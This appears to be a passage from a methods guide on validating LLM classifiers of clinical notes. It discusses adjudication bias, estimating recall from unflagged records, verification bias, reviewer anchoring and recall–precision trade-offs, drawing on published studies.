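The adjudicator should not know which answer came from the model. Having the adjudicator label the record afresh, without seeing either answer, is better still. Mixing in some records on which the model and abstractor agree helps too, because an adjudicator who receives only disputes knows that either the model or the abstractor got each record wrong.

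Blinding is harder when the LLM explains its answers, because the adjudicator has a written argument with quotations for one answer and often only a "no" for the other. Goodman and colleagues found the LLM's reasons much quicker to read than the notes, and they checked these reasons against the text for all 67 disputed notes from the two sites. Their article does not describe the re-reading as blind. A quotation can draw attention to a sentence that settles the question, but when the note is ambiguous, it can also persuade the adjudicator to accept the LLM's answer.

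One of their examples shows how hard that may be to judge. A note mentions a caretaker who lives with the patient at home, but its allergy list cites a "rehab medication sheet". The abstractor relied on the statement about home and marked the note negative. The LLM flagged the note based on the allergy list, and its reason didn't mention the statement about home. An adjudicator who saw only that reason would miss the evidence for a negative label. A project can still benefit from the LLM's quotations by having the adjudicator record a blind answer first, then look at the LLM's evidence and record any change.

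The adjudicator also needs to be more reliable than the readers whose dispute they settle. The FDA guidance says that repeating either of the original tests provides no useful information about performance. In chart review, this is a reason to use a specialist as the adjudicator, or to give the adjudicator more time or a fuller record.

Test makers still differ in how they handle disagreements. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports the re-tests of disputed samples separately and leaves the main agreement figures unchanged. An independent laboratory did those re-tests without knowing the original results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%" after researchers re-tested 62 disputed results, 34 of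 which they could not resolve.

### Four more re-readings

Researchers have re-read disagreements for several other clinical tasks. *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) compared an LLM system with 100 abstractions for a US quality measure on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections* (Rodriguez-Nava, Egoryan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether an infection came from a central line, a tube placed in a large vein. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026) used an LLM to look for 17 signs and symptoms in 100 neurology notes. *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence*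 (Hoelzle, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to find and date recurrences in years of notes and scored it against cancer registries.

| | Disagreements re-read | Human label judged wrong | Agreements re-read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman and colleagues, Hopkins | 44 | 37 | None |
| Boussina and colleagues | 10 | 4 | 10% |
| Rodriguez-Nava and colleagues | 17 | None reported | None |
| Hier and colleagues | 83 of 105 | 45 | None |
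| Hoelzle and colleagues | 173 | 64 | None |

The share of disagreements that are human errors ranges from none to 84%, the figure at Hopkins. It depends on how carefully the records were labeled, how good the model is, and whether the model and the abstractor had the same information.

The sepsis labels went through much more checking than those at Hopkins. An analyst from an outside company abstracted each chart through a 63-step process, a nurse reviewed the result, and a physician reviewed it again. Even so, the physician who chaired the hospital's sepsis committee found that four of the ten disagreements were human mistakes. In two of those four, the abstractors had overlooked clear documentation of a suspected infection. The other six disagreements were the system's mistakes, three of them because it did not receive the necessary data fields.

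Boussina and colleagues also had the same physician re-read a random 10% of the agreements, which none of the other four did. The physician agreed with every one. But the sample was only nine of 90 records, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong answers among the agreements reaches 34%.

In the bloodstream infection study, the LLM identified 16 of the 20 infections from central lines but correctly ruled them out in only 7 of the 20 other patients. Of its 17 disagreements with the infection specialists, 11 came from information that it had not been given, such as the fact that four patients already had the infection when they were admitted. The specialists could search the whole chart and took an average of 75 minutes per patient, while the LLM received only the blood culture results that had triggered the review and the last two progress notes from the relevant period.

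When the researchers supplied the missing facts, the LLM changed to the specialists' answer for 10 of those 11 patients. Recall rose from 80% to 90% and specificity from 35% to 75%. This suggests that missing text was the main problem, but the new scores have the same bias as discrepant analysis. The researchers already knew which facts the LLM had lacked, and they added them only for the disputed patients. Extra chart text might have turned some right answers into wrong ones for the 23 patients on whom the LLM had agreed with the specialists.

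Missing text also explains many misses in the lung cancer study. Of 39 apparent misses, 16 had no supporting documentation in the notes the LLM read, often because the confirmation was in an operative report, which the visit summaries did not include. Another 15 were the LLM's own errors, and the remaining 8 came from the instructions or the way the system grouped events. Someone measuring how well the LLM reads should set the 16 aside, but they are still missed cases for anyone counting recurrences. The researchers had already excluded the fewer than 1% of patients who had no note on or after the date of recurrence, because no program could have found those recurrences in the text.

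Hoelzle and colleagues examined apparent false alarms more closely than apparent misses. A computer scientist and a trained analyst first identified 38 of the 134 apparent false alarms as clear LLM errors. A chest radiologist then reviewed the other 96, using the patients' scans where they existed. Of these, 64 were valid recurrences that the registry lacked or had recorded incorrectly. Nobody reviewed scans for the apparent misses.

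After the team corrected the reference labels, the LLM's F1 for detecting which patients had a recurrence rose from 72.9% to 84.6% with hospital progress notes as input. This is discrepant analysis, so the higher figure is probably too favorable, although the lower one penalizes the LLM for gaps in the registry. The finding that the registry is incomplete doesn't depend on either score. The number of missing recurrences is less certain, because the 134 false alarms come from separate runs on two types of notes, and the same recurrence could appear in both.

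In a study by Hier and colleagues, a pre-medical student and a senior neurologist labeled the notes independently and disagreed on 165 of 1,700 labels. The neurologist then settled all 165, keeping their own first answer 93 times and adopting the student's 72 times. The neurologist's willingness to change answers is reassuring, but the changes also show how unreliable even an expert's first reading can be.

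The neurologist, like the lung specialists, helped to form the reference used to judge their own labels, and so still has an advantage. Based on the published counts, the neurologist's original labels match the final ones 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the student's and 93.8% for those of the LLM, GPT-5.2. Hier and colleagues acknowledge that an independent committee would have been better and might have reduced incorporation bias, which arises when a method under evaluation also contributes to the reference.

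Careful double labeling still left some symptoms unlabeled. The LLM had 83 apparent false positives, and a later review judged 45 of them likely valid. The reviewers started from the passages the LLM had cited, so they knew its answers. They did not review its 22 apparent misses, because the LLM cites no evidence for a symptom it doesn't report, and checking those labels would have meant rereading the notes. The team kept the original labels and scores and presented the review only as a description of the errors, which avoids the bias of correcting only the apparent false positives.

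A report of human errors is hard to use without a count. Klusty, Solie and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records*, compared an LLM with expert labels for 100 patients and found that several of the LLM's apparent errors were omissions or mistakes in the labels, but they don't report how many. For stroke, the LLM had 3 correct flags and 11 apparent false alarms. If two of those false alarms were label errors, its precision would rise from 21% to 36%.

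### When the re-reading overturns the LLM

People made the original labels in the studies above, but Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to make them in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They tested whether a language model trained on patients' notes would reveal sensitive diagnoses, such as depression or HIV. GPT-5 read the notes to establish which patients had each of six diagnoses. It also judged whether the trained model's output disclosed them.

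To check GPT-5's labels, a blinded annotator labeled a random sample of 300 generated notes. The annotator rejected 19 of the 51 notes that GPT-5 had marked positive. In 15 of those 19, GPT-5 had relied on symptoms alone. The annotator found no positives that GPT-5 had missed.

A reviewer then checked every positive label that rested only on symptoms and overturned 118 of 186 for patients (63%) and 890 of 1,084 for generated notes (82%). An evaluation that treated GPT-5's labels as correct would have counted many patients without a diagnosis as cases, and a classifier that correctly left them unflagged would have been scored as missing them.

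Some of these reversals stem more from different rules for judging the notes than from misreading. Under the instructions for generated notes, GPT-5 was to answer "positive" if a reader could "reasonably guess" the diagnosis, and symptoms counted as sufficient evidence. The reviewer checked whether the cited passages disclosed the diagnosis. A note that describes low mood and poor sleep could therefore be positive for depression under GPT-5's instructions but not under the reviewer's standard.

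The checks were done in a sensible order. A blinded review of a random sample, including records on which GPT-5 and the annotator agreed, first showed which kind of label tended to be wrong. The larger review then concentrated on that kind. It could only remove positive labels, but the sample had given some reason to expect few missed positives. That reason is weaker for the patient labels, because the sample contained only generated notes.

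At Hopkins, re-reading confirmed 35 of the 41 positives that only the LLM had found, whereas here it rejected most of the symptom-only positives. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. An admission note often names the facility where a patient has been staying, but inferring a diagnosis from symptoms takes judgment. Hier and colleagues likewise found that some of the LLM's errors in the multiple sclerosis notes were symptoms inferred from a patient's medication or from weak, indirect evidence.

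## Searching for missed cases among records classified as negative

Goodman and colleagues could check the LLM against a human label for every note because abstractors had read all 2,087. A hospital that runs a classifier over its whole archive has no such labels. Staff read the notes that the classifier flags because they have to act on them, so they can calculate its precision. In the running example, they would read the 484 flagged notes but have no reason to open the other 9,516, which contain the 10 missed cases, about one in every 950 notes.

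The elusion rate, a term from legal document search, is the share of unflagged records that are cases. Here it is 10 in 9,516, or 0.11%. A low elusion rate is weak evidence of good recall, because most records are non-cases whatever the classifier does. A program that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of only 2%. If the classifier found 190 cases and had an elusion rate of 0.5%, it would have missed 48 cases, for a recall of 80%.

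### Three sampling designs

The simplest design is to have a reviewer label a random sample of all 10,000 notes, then estimate recall as the share of cases in the sample that the classifier flagged. A sample of 1,000 notes would contain about 980 non-cases, enough to measure specificity to within about one percentage point, but only about 20 cases. If the classifier flagged 19 of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from 75% to 99.9%. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either side would take about 200 cases, which means reading all 10,000 notes.

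A stratified sample divides the notes into groups, called strata, and reads a larger share of the groups where misses are more likely. Many classifiers give each note a score and flag those above a threshold, so the notes just below the threshold are an obvious group to read heavily. Because the reviewer reads different shares of each group, the counts need weights:

estimated cases in a stratum = cases found × (notes in the stratum / notes read)

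Recall is the estimated number of flagged cases divided by the estimated number of cases in all strata.

The third design has two strata, flagged and unflagged, and samples only the unflagged notes. It suits a hospital whose staff already read every flagged note. For the comparison below, suppose that 8 of the 10 missed cases are among the 1,000 notes that scored just below the threshold.

| Design | Notes read | Weight per note | Likely result | Estimated misses |
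|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 1,000 of 10,000 | 10 | 19 flagged cases, 1 missed | 10 |
| Stratified by score | All 484 flagged | 1 | 190 cases | |
| | 500 of 1,000 just below the threshold | 2 | 4 missed cases | 8 |
| | 500 of the other 8,516 | 17 | None | 0 |
| Negatives only | All 484 flagged | 1 | 190 cases | |
| | 1,000 of 9,516 unflagged | 9.5 | 1 missed case | 10 |

All three designs give the right number of misses on average, but any one sample can be far off. If the reviewer reads 1,000 unflagged notes, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 9 for the sample of negatives and about 6 for the stratified sample. The stratified design still depends heavily on the low-scoring notes. About one time in nine, the reviewer would find one of the two cases there, and that single note would add 17 to the estimated number of misses, so estimated recall would be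 88% instead of 96%.

Stratifying by score helps only if the missed cases score close to the threshold. A note that records the condition with an unfamiliar abbreviation may score near zero. An LLM that answers only "yes" or "no" gives no score, though evaluators can stratify by diagnosis codes or keywords instead.

### How many notes to read

Suppose the reviewer reads 500 unflagged notes, chosen at random, and finds no case. The best estimate of the elusion rate is then zero, which would make recall 100%. To find out how many misses are still plausible, let e be the true elusion rate. The chance that 500 notes contain no case is (1 − e)^500. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the upper 95% limit:

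e = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) = 0.6%

If reviewers find no missed cases in a sample of notes classified as negative, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the proportion missed is approximately 3 divided by the number of notes read. For 500 notes, the limit is 0.6%, which corresponds to 57 missed cases among 9,516 notes. The classifier may therefore have found only 190 of 247 cases, a recall of 77%. Papers more often report a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end here is 0.74%, or 70 missed cases and a recall of 73%.

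| Unflagged notes read, no case found | Upper limit on elusion rate | Most cases missed | Lowest recall | Chance of finding none if 10 were missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60% | 57 | 77% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 28 | 87% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 14 | 93% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9 | 95% | 2% |

To show that recall is at least 90%, the reviewer would have to read about 1,350 notes without finding a missed case. A project shouldn't count on that, as the last column of the table shows. If 10 cases are missing, a reviewer who reads 2,000 notes will usually find about two of them. Finding two puts the upper limit at 30 missed cases and the lower limit on recall at 86%. (These limits don't account for the reviewer having read a fifth of the unflagged notes. Adjusting for that lowers 30 to 27.) Reading 2,000 notes takes 83 hours at 2.5 minutes per note, the abstractors' average at Hopkins.

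Recall is much harder to estimate for rarer conditions. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the same classifier would find 19 of 20 cases. But a reviewer who read 500 unflagged notes and found no missed cases could conclude only that the classifier had missed at most 58, so recall might be as low as 25%.

A targeted search requires less reading than a random sample. The hospital could run a second classifier or a keyword search over the unflagged notes and review the ones it picks out. If that uncovers 6 missed cases, recall is at most 190 in 196, or 97%. But the search can't set a lower limit on recall, because both the original classifier and the search may miss some cases. Combining the two approaches works better. The reviewer reads every note from the targeted search and a random sample of the rest, and each group gets its own weight.

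Šuvalov, Umov and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, estimated recall by sampling only notes classified as negative. They used an LLM, Llama 3.1-70B, to find out why patients had stopped taking antidiabetic drugs or statins. They used prescription records to identify people who had bought a drug and then not bought it again for a year, and ran the LLM on those people's notes from that year. A medical expert then read 100 notes per drug class in which the LLM had found no reason for stopping.

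| | Antidiabetics | Statins |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 24,040 | 27,290 |
| Notes where the LLM found a reason and a matching drug | 625 | 233 |
| Misses in 100 notes: reason and matching drug | 0 | 0 |
| Misses in 100 notes: any reason | 1 | 2 |
| Estimated recall for any reason (95% interval) | 91% (65% to 100%) | 82% (57% to 97%) |

Each note in these samples represented more than 200 others, so the estimates depend on very few missed cases. Finding three missed cases among the statin notes instead of two would have lowered estimated recall from 82% to about 75%.

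Šuvalov and colleagues gave no recall for the stricter task, in which the note had to contain both the reason and the right drug, because the expert found no misses. However, zero misses in 100 notes is compatible with an elusion rate of 3%, which would mean about 650 to 800 missed notes in each drug class. Based on the measured precision, about 580 of the antidiabetic extractions and 220 of the statin extractions were correct. As a rough lower limit, recall on the stricter task could therefore be a little under half for antidiabetics and under a quarter for statins. It is probably much higher, but 100 notes are too few to show that. Šuvalov and colleagues also point out that a sample this small can't rule out systematic errors, such as an LLM always missing one kind of reason.

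### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when a record's chance of being checked depends on the classifier's output. Suppose reviewers read all 484 flagged notes and 500 of the 9,516 unflagged ones, and find 190 cases in the flagged notes and 1 in the unflagged notes. If they calculate recall directly from the pooled notes, they get 190 out of 191, or 99.5%. This calculation treats the 500 unflagged notes they read as if they were all of the unflagged notes.

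Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It takes the share of cases among the checked notes in each group and applies it to the whole group:

recall = F × f / (F × f + U × u)

F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged notes, and f and u are the shares of reviewed notes in each group that are cases. Corrected recall is F × f / (F × f + U × u). In the example, F × f is 190 and U × u is 9,516 × 1/500, or about 19, so corrected recall is 190/209, or about 91%. The weighting is the same as in the sample of negatives.

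The correction assumes that, within each group, whether a note was checked is unrelated to whether it was a case. That assumption fails if clinicians open unflagged notes because a patient worries them. They might find 5 cases in 500 notes that way, and the formula would turn these into 95 misses and a recall of 67%, which could make a good classifier look poor. If the project team knows what prompted the checks, it can calculate the shares separately for patients who worried clinicians and for other patients.

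Weighting cannot correct the recall estimate when reviewers check none of the unflagged notes, because u is then unknown. The only known cases are those the classifier flagged, so measured recall is always 100%, regardless of how many cases the classifier missed.

Screening the notes before the evaluation causes a less obvious version of the problem. Suppose a project sends reviewers only notes that contain the word "diabetes". The word appears in 180 of the 200 cases, and the classifier finds 178 of those, but it finds only 12 of the 20 cases described in other words. Its recall is 99% on the screened notes and 95% on all cases. The classifier often has trouble with the same cases that the keyword misses, and screening removes those cases from the test.

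A screening model can have the same effect. In *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records*, Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues (2026) used a small LLM, Gemma3-4b, to pick out notes that might describe self-harm, because they wanted to avoid the bias of a keyword list. It flagged 11,655 notes from the records of 1,000 randomly chosen psychiatric patients in Oxford. Two researchers labeled a random 1,352 of these. A larger model from the same family, Gemma3-27b, had a recall of 91% for self-harm on the 268 notes set aside for testing.

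That recall applies only to notes that the smaller model had flagged, because nobody labeled the others. If the smaller model finds 90% of the notes that describe self-harm, the larger model's recall over all notes could be from 82% to 92%, depending on how many of the remaining 10% it would find. A hospital that ran the two models in sequence would have a recall of 82%.

Kormilitzin and colleagues write that drawing the 1,352 notes at random reduced the selection bias. The random draw kept particular patients or periods from dominating the corpus, but the sample still represents only flagged notes. Judging by the timing labels, about 31% of the labeled notes described an act of self-harm, so the smaller model flagged many notes that did not describe one and may have missed few that did.

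The smaller and larger models may also overlook the same notes. The larger model repeatedly missed self-harm mentioned briefly in a long account of the patient's life. If the smaller model has the same weakness, the screen would have removed those notes before the test. Kormilitzin and colleagues acknowledge that the shared model family could favor Gemma3-27b over RoBERTa, the older type of model they compared it with, but say that the screen removed easy negatives and that RoBERTa did slightly better on a simplified task. RoBERTa's result is reasonable evidence that the corpus doesn't strongly favor one model, but it doesn't show whether the screen inflated recall for both Gemma3-27b and RoBERTa.

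They suggest adding a truly random sample of notes, which would take a modest amount of work. The full database averages about 119 notes per patient, so the 1,000 patients probably had close to 120,000 notes, of which about 107,000 were unflagged. If someone read 500 of the unflagged notes and found no self-harm, the upper limit on missed notes would be about 640. With roughly 3,600 true cases among the flagged notes, the smaller model's recall would then be at least 85%.

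Wilson, Riddles and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and validation of respiratory virus immunization using natural language processing*, tested hand-written rules for finding Covid, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) immunizations in progress notes from Colorado. Two reviewers read 400 notes, one per patient, including notes that the rules had not flagged. Recall was 97% for Covid, 92% for influenza and 96% for RSV.

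The team chose the 400 patients from strata defined partly by whether an early prototype of the rules had found a vaccination. This ensured enough cases, but it probably raised the share of cases that the final rules could find. The article describes no weighting to correct for this. How much this matters depends on the stratum sizes, which the article doesn't report. In the running example, a sample of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged notes would contain about 79 flagged cases and most likely no missed ones, so unweighted recall would usually be 100%. If the sample included one missed case, unweighted recall would still be about 99%. With weighting, that case would represent 48 missed cases, and recall would be 80%.

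Wilson and colleagues also compared the rules with coded vaccination records for the whole sample. Recall against those records was only 9% for Covid, 12% for influenza and 10% for RSV, mainly because most vaccinations never appear in the progress notes. Reading more unflagged notes could not have revealed those vaccinations.

### Reviewers who see the classifier's output

Even a well-drawn sample gives a wrong estimate of recall if the classifier's output influences the reviewers who label the records, an effect called anchoring. Anchoring matters more for recall than for most other scores because reviewers who rely on the classifier are most likely to overlook the cases it missed.

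The reviewers in the vaccine study used a tool that displayed the whole note and highlighted any phrase the rules had identified as a vaccination. If the rules had found nothing, the tool highlighted the words "COVID", "RSV", "influenza", "vaccination", "vaccine" and "shot" instead. The entry "Moderna x2, last dose in October" contains none of these words, so a reviewer scanning the highlights could easily miss it.

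The two reviewers worked independently but saw the same highlights, so their kappas of 0.77 to 0.97 don't rule out that the highlights influenced them both. They rejected 29% of the rules' flags for Covid and 43% for RSV. This is reassuring about precision, but it is little evidence of whether they noticed vaccinations in notes where the tool had highlighted nothing useful.

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) separated these two kinds of error. They asked 18 clinicians to mark every medical concept in a set of notes and label each one from a large vocabulary. In the second stage, some clinicians started from notes in which a program had already marked the easier concepts, about three-quarters of the total. In the standard version, all these marks were in the right place, but 15% had the wrong label.

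The median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong labels unchanged. Individual rates ranged from 8% to 58% and had no clear relation to how well the clinicians had done without help. The suggestions had a larger effect on the concepts the program had left unmarked. Clinicians with suggestions found a median of 58% of these, compared with 74% for clinicians without. Compared with their own first-stage results, the results of clinicians with suggestions fell by 12 percentage points on average, while those of the others rose by 4. In the exit survey, the clinicians said the suggestions had made the remaining concepts easier to find.

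Only three clinicians worked without suggestions in the second stage, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The drop from their own earlier results is better evidence. Such a gap could change the recall that an evaluation reports. Suppose a classifier finds 100 of 200 cases, a true recall of 50%, and reviewers confirm all 100. If the reviewers also find 74 of the 100 missed cases, apparent recall is 57%. If they find only 58, it is 63%.

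Recent experiments with LLMs give mixed results, and few involve clinical notes. *Digital Registrar* (2026) includes a direct test, in which two pathologists built the reference labels for a set of cancer reports by editing an LLM's drafts. They later labeled 196 of the reports again without the drafts. Kappa changed by 0.015 on average and stayed the same in 72 of the 93 comparisons. The paper concludes that agreement would have been similar without the LLM.

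The two pathologists could agree just as often even if the drafts changed their labels, and the paper's main text doesn't report how often the drafts moved those labels toward the LLM's. The pathologists had also seen the same reports before and may have remembered some of them. Still, the result suggests that experts who extract fairly definite facts from pathology reports are not easily swayed.

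Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) used a similar design outside medicine and found the opposite. The same people labeled texts first alone and then by correcting an LLM's labels. In the second round they agreed much more, and the mix of labels changed significantly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also found that LLM suggestions anchored paid online workers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but it leaves open whether experts would be more resistant. Ambiguity may explain much of the contrast with the pathologists. If so, anchoring should be a greater risk for a label such as "possible infarction" than for the size of a tumor.

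Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead doctors who read images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right next step for 84.0% of simulated breast cases with correct LLM risk estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Senior residents maintained their diagnostic accuracy. These tasks involve a single judgment about each case, so they are better evidence of how readers accept a wrong answer than of how they overlook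 a missing one.

Suggestions can also improve labels. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, reviewers who worked with an LLM's extracted values were faster than those working by hand and at least as accurate. They did better on items such as a family history of cancer, which a person searching many notes under time pressure may miss. Levy and colleagues found that suggestions slightly raised the share of all concepts that clinicians labeled correctly, even though the clinicians found fewer of the concepts that the suggestions had not marked. A hospital may therefore get a better database by showing reviewers the classifier's output, but to measure the classifier's recall it needs labels from people who have not seen that output.

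Recording blind labels first can serve both purposes, as it does in adjudication. Levy and colleagues suggest that a second reviewer could then add anything the program found that the first reviewer missed.

Even with the flags hidden, reviewers who know that they are reading only unflagged notes will soon expect to find nothing, because only about one note in 950 contains a case. The project can mix in some known cases to counter this and to measure how attentive the reviewers are. Suppose it adds 50 known cases to the 500 unflagged notes, and the reviewer finds 45 of them but no other cases. The reviewer catches about 90% of cases, so the upper limit on missed cases rises from 57 to 63, and the lower limit on recall falls from 77% to 75%. The true limit on missed cases could be higher still, because the known cases are probably ones that the classifier flagged, and those may be easier to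 spot than the ones it missed.

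## When to put recall first and when precision

Lowering a score threshold, or telling an LLM to answer "yes" when in doubt, usually finds more cases but also produces more false alarms. Chubak and colleagues (2012), in *Tradeoffs between accuracy measures for electronic health care data algorithms*, argue that the right balance depends on what the labels are for. The table lists their recommendations and the most damaging error for each use.

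| Use of the labels | Measure to put first | Most damaging error |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing records for a more accurate check, such as chart review | Recall | A missed case never reaches the check |
| Measuring a common exposure | Recall | An exposed patient ends up in the comparison group |
| Deciding who had an outcome | Specificity | False positives blur the difference between groups |
| Assembling a group of patients with a condition | Precision | People without the condition join the group |
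| Keeping people with a condition out of a study | Negative predictive value | A missed case enters the study |

Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged records that are not cases, or one minus the elusion rate.

### Flags that a person will review

The case for recall is strongest when a person reviews every flag and nobody opens the other records. In the running example, a reviewer who opens one of the 294 false alarms loses a few minutes and corrects the error, but nobody will correct the 10 misses.

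Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, make a similar argument about LLM tools that summarize patients' records or answer questions about them. They consider omissions the neglected error. A tool can link each statement to the note it came from, so a clinician can check a doubtful one, although many don't. An omission has no link, so the only complete check is to read the whole record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

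In an ongoing interview study by Roberts, all eight clinicians interviewed so far raised invented facts as a concern, but none had thought seriously about omissions until asked. The sample is small, and Roberts and colleagues know of no large study of the harm omissions cause. They also expect the search step, which selects the passages an LLM reads, to improve more slowly than the LLMs themselves. The lung cancer study described earlier gives some support to their concern about search, since 16 of its 39 apparent misses had no supporting text in the notes the LLM received.

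In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) accepted very low precision to get high recall. At Stanford, they used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to look for surgical site infections in the notes that followed 5,299 operations. Infection prevention staff had already found 146 such infections through the hospital's usual surveillance.

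| | Infection found by staff | No infection found by staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 146 | 1,576 | 1,722 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 3,577 | 3,577 |
| Total | 146 | 5,153 | 5,299 |

Precision was 8.5%, or about 11 false alarms for each infection correctly flagged. Even so, staff who read only the flagged charts would read 1,722 instead of 5,299. Miranti and colleagues report a 66% reduction, but their counts give 67.5%.

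The 95% confidence interval for 146 out of 146 starts at 97.5%, so the LLM might still miss one infection in 40. The human review used as the reference is a bigger worry. Staff had reviewed 28 kinds of procedure preselected with Bugsy, a program in the hospital's record system that picks out possible infections for manual review. If Bugsy and the LLM both missed an infection, the table counts it as a true negative. If this happened in only 0.5% of the 3,577 unflagged operations, the LLM would have missed 18 infections and its recall would be 89%. The article doesn't describe anyone separately reviewing a sample of those operations.

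The saving is uncertain for the same reason. Stanford's staff already use Bugsy to narrow down the charts, so they would not read all 5,299 even without the LLM. Miranti and colleagues acknowledge that the 66% saving may be an overestimate and recommend comparing Bugsy and the LLM directly. A hospital without such software would gain more.

Two infection prevention professionals who tried the tool thought it might take more of their time, and they disliked that it ignored laboratory results. But they also saw it as an extra check that made them more confident that "a no is really a no". If that confidence leads staff to stop opening unflagged charts, they will have no way to discover any cases the tool missed.

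In a sample of 50 false alarms, the LLM had often mistaken harmless collections of fluid for infections, misread words such as "discharge" and "output", or flagged patients whose operation was meant to treat an existing infection. Clearer instructions or a stronger model could probably remove many of these errors, but the team would have to measure recall again after any change.

Other reports of perfect recall are based on far fewer cases. *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, by Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues, tested six LLMs on messages that patients had sent to an epilepsy clinic. Five neurologists labeled each message as urgent or not, and they agreed unanimously on 384 of 503. Judging by the published intervals, only 13 of the 384 were urgent. Five LLMs found all 13, which gives a confidence interval for recall of 75% to 100%.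 Using only unanimous labels also leaves out the messages on which the neurologists disagreed.

The sixth LLM found 9 of the 13 urgent messages, a recall of 69%, but its negative predictive value was 99%. Moura Junior and colleagues made negative predictive value a primary outcome alongside recall because they wanted to avoid missing urgent messages. But negative predictive value, like the elusion rate, is a poor guide to recall when cases are rare.

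*Scalable screening for emergency department missed opportunities for diagnosis* measures the burden of false alarms in physician time. Hospitals use simple rules, such as a return within 72 hours followed by admission, to pick out emergency visits that may have involved a diagnostic error. In the study, an LLM screened the charts selected by these rules. Physicians needed a median of five minutes to review a chart, and reading only the charts the LLM flagged cut review time by up to half.

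Recall should come first here because finding a serious error is worth spending five minutes. However, the LLM's recall varied widely. It was 100% for patients who returned within 10 days and went to intensive care, though the lower confidence limit was 56.6%. For patients who moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within 24 hours, it was 55.6%. If physicians read only the flagged charts in that group, they would miss nearly half of the errors.

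### Labels that enter an analysis unreviewed

False positives do more harm when nobody reviews the flags. Suppose researchers compare 10,000 treated patients with 10,000 untreated ones, and the true risks of some outcome are 2% and 1%. The risk ratio, the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group, is 2.0. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, give the formula for the risk that the researchers will observe in each group:

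observed risk = true risk × recall + (1 − true risk) × (1 − specificity)

| | Events, treated | Events, untreated | Risk ratio | Extra events in treated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 200 | 100 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Recall 60%, specificity 100% | 120 | 60 | 2.0 | 60 |
| Recall 60%, specificity 99.9% | 130 | 70 | 1.86 | 60 |
| Recall 95%, specificity 97% | 484 | 392 | 1.23 | 92 |

A classifier with 60% recall and perfect specificity misses the same share of events in both groups, so the ratio stays at 2.0. The classifier from the running example finds nearly all the events but adds 294 false ones to the treated group and 297 to the untreated group. Adding nearly equal numbers to both groups reduces the ratio to 1.23. Goldstein and colleagues note that the observed ratio is nearly unbiased when specificity is nearly perfect, whatever the recall. This condition is strict when the outcome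 is rare. In the third row, one false positive per 1,000 non-cases lowers the ratio to 1.86.

The biased result also looks more certain than it should. With 484 and 392 apparent events, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.08 to 1.41, which excludes the true value of 2.0. With 120 and 60 events, the interval runs from about 1.47 to 2.72. It is wider because the classifier missed so many events, but it includes the true value. Adding patients would narrow both intervals but would not move the first one closer to 2.0.

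However, the argument for specificity depends on reporting a ratio. If the researchers want to know how many extra events the treatment causes, the classifier with 95% recall does better. When the true number is 100, it gives 92, while the classifier with 60% recall gives 60. The observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by recall + specificity − 1 (Youden's J, introduced earlier), so a percentage point of recall matters as much as a point of specificity.

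Both calculations assume that the classifier's recall and specificity are the same in the two groups. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the example of a safety study that uses an LLM to find rashes and allergic reactions in the notes of patients on a new antibiotic. Clinicians may watch those patients more closely and describe a rash more explicitly. If the LLM then finds 80% of the rashes in the treated group and 60% in the comparison group, a drug with no effect on rashes will appear to have a risk ratio of 1.33, even with perfect specificity. Goldstein and colleagues consider unequal errors the most defensible default assumption, because validation studies are usually too small to show that the errors are equal.

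Precision comes first when researchers need a group of patients who really have a condition but don't need to find every such patient. A laboratory study of rheumatoid arthritis might need 500 patients, and it makes little difference if the classifier missed another 300 at the hospital. The missed patients matter if the researchers want to generalize their results. According to *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness*, many definitions used in health-record research, including some for rheumatoid arthritis and dementia, require several pieces of evidence before a patient counts as a case. The resulting groups may not be representative of people with the condition. The paper adds that validation studies have often measured precision but rarely the number of missed patients.

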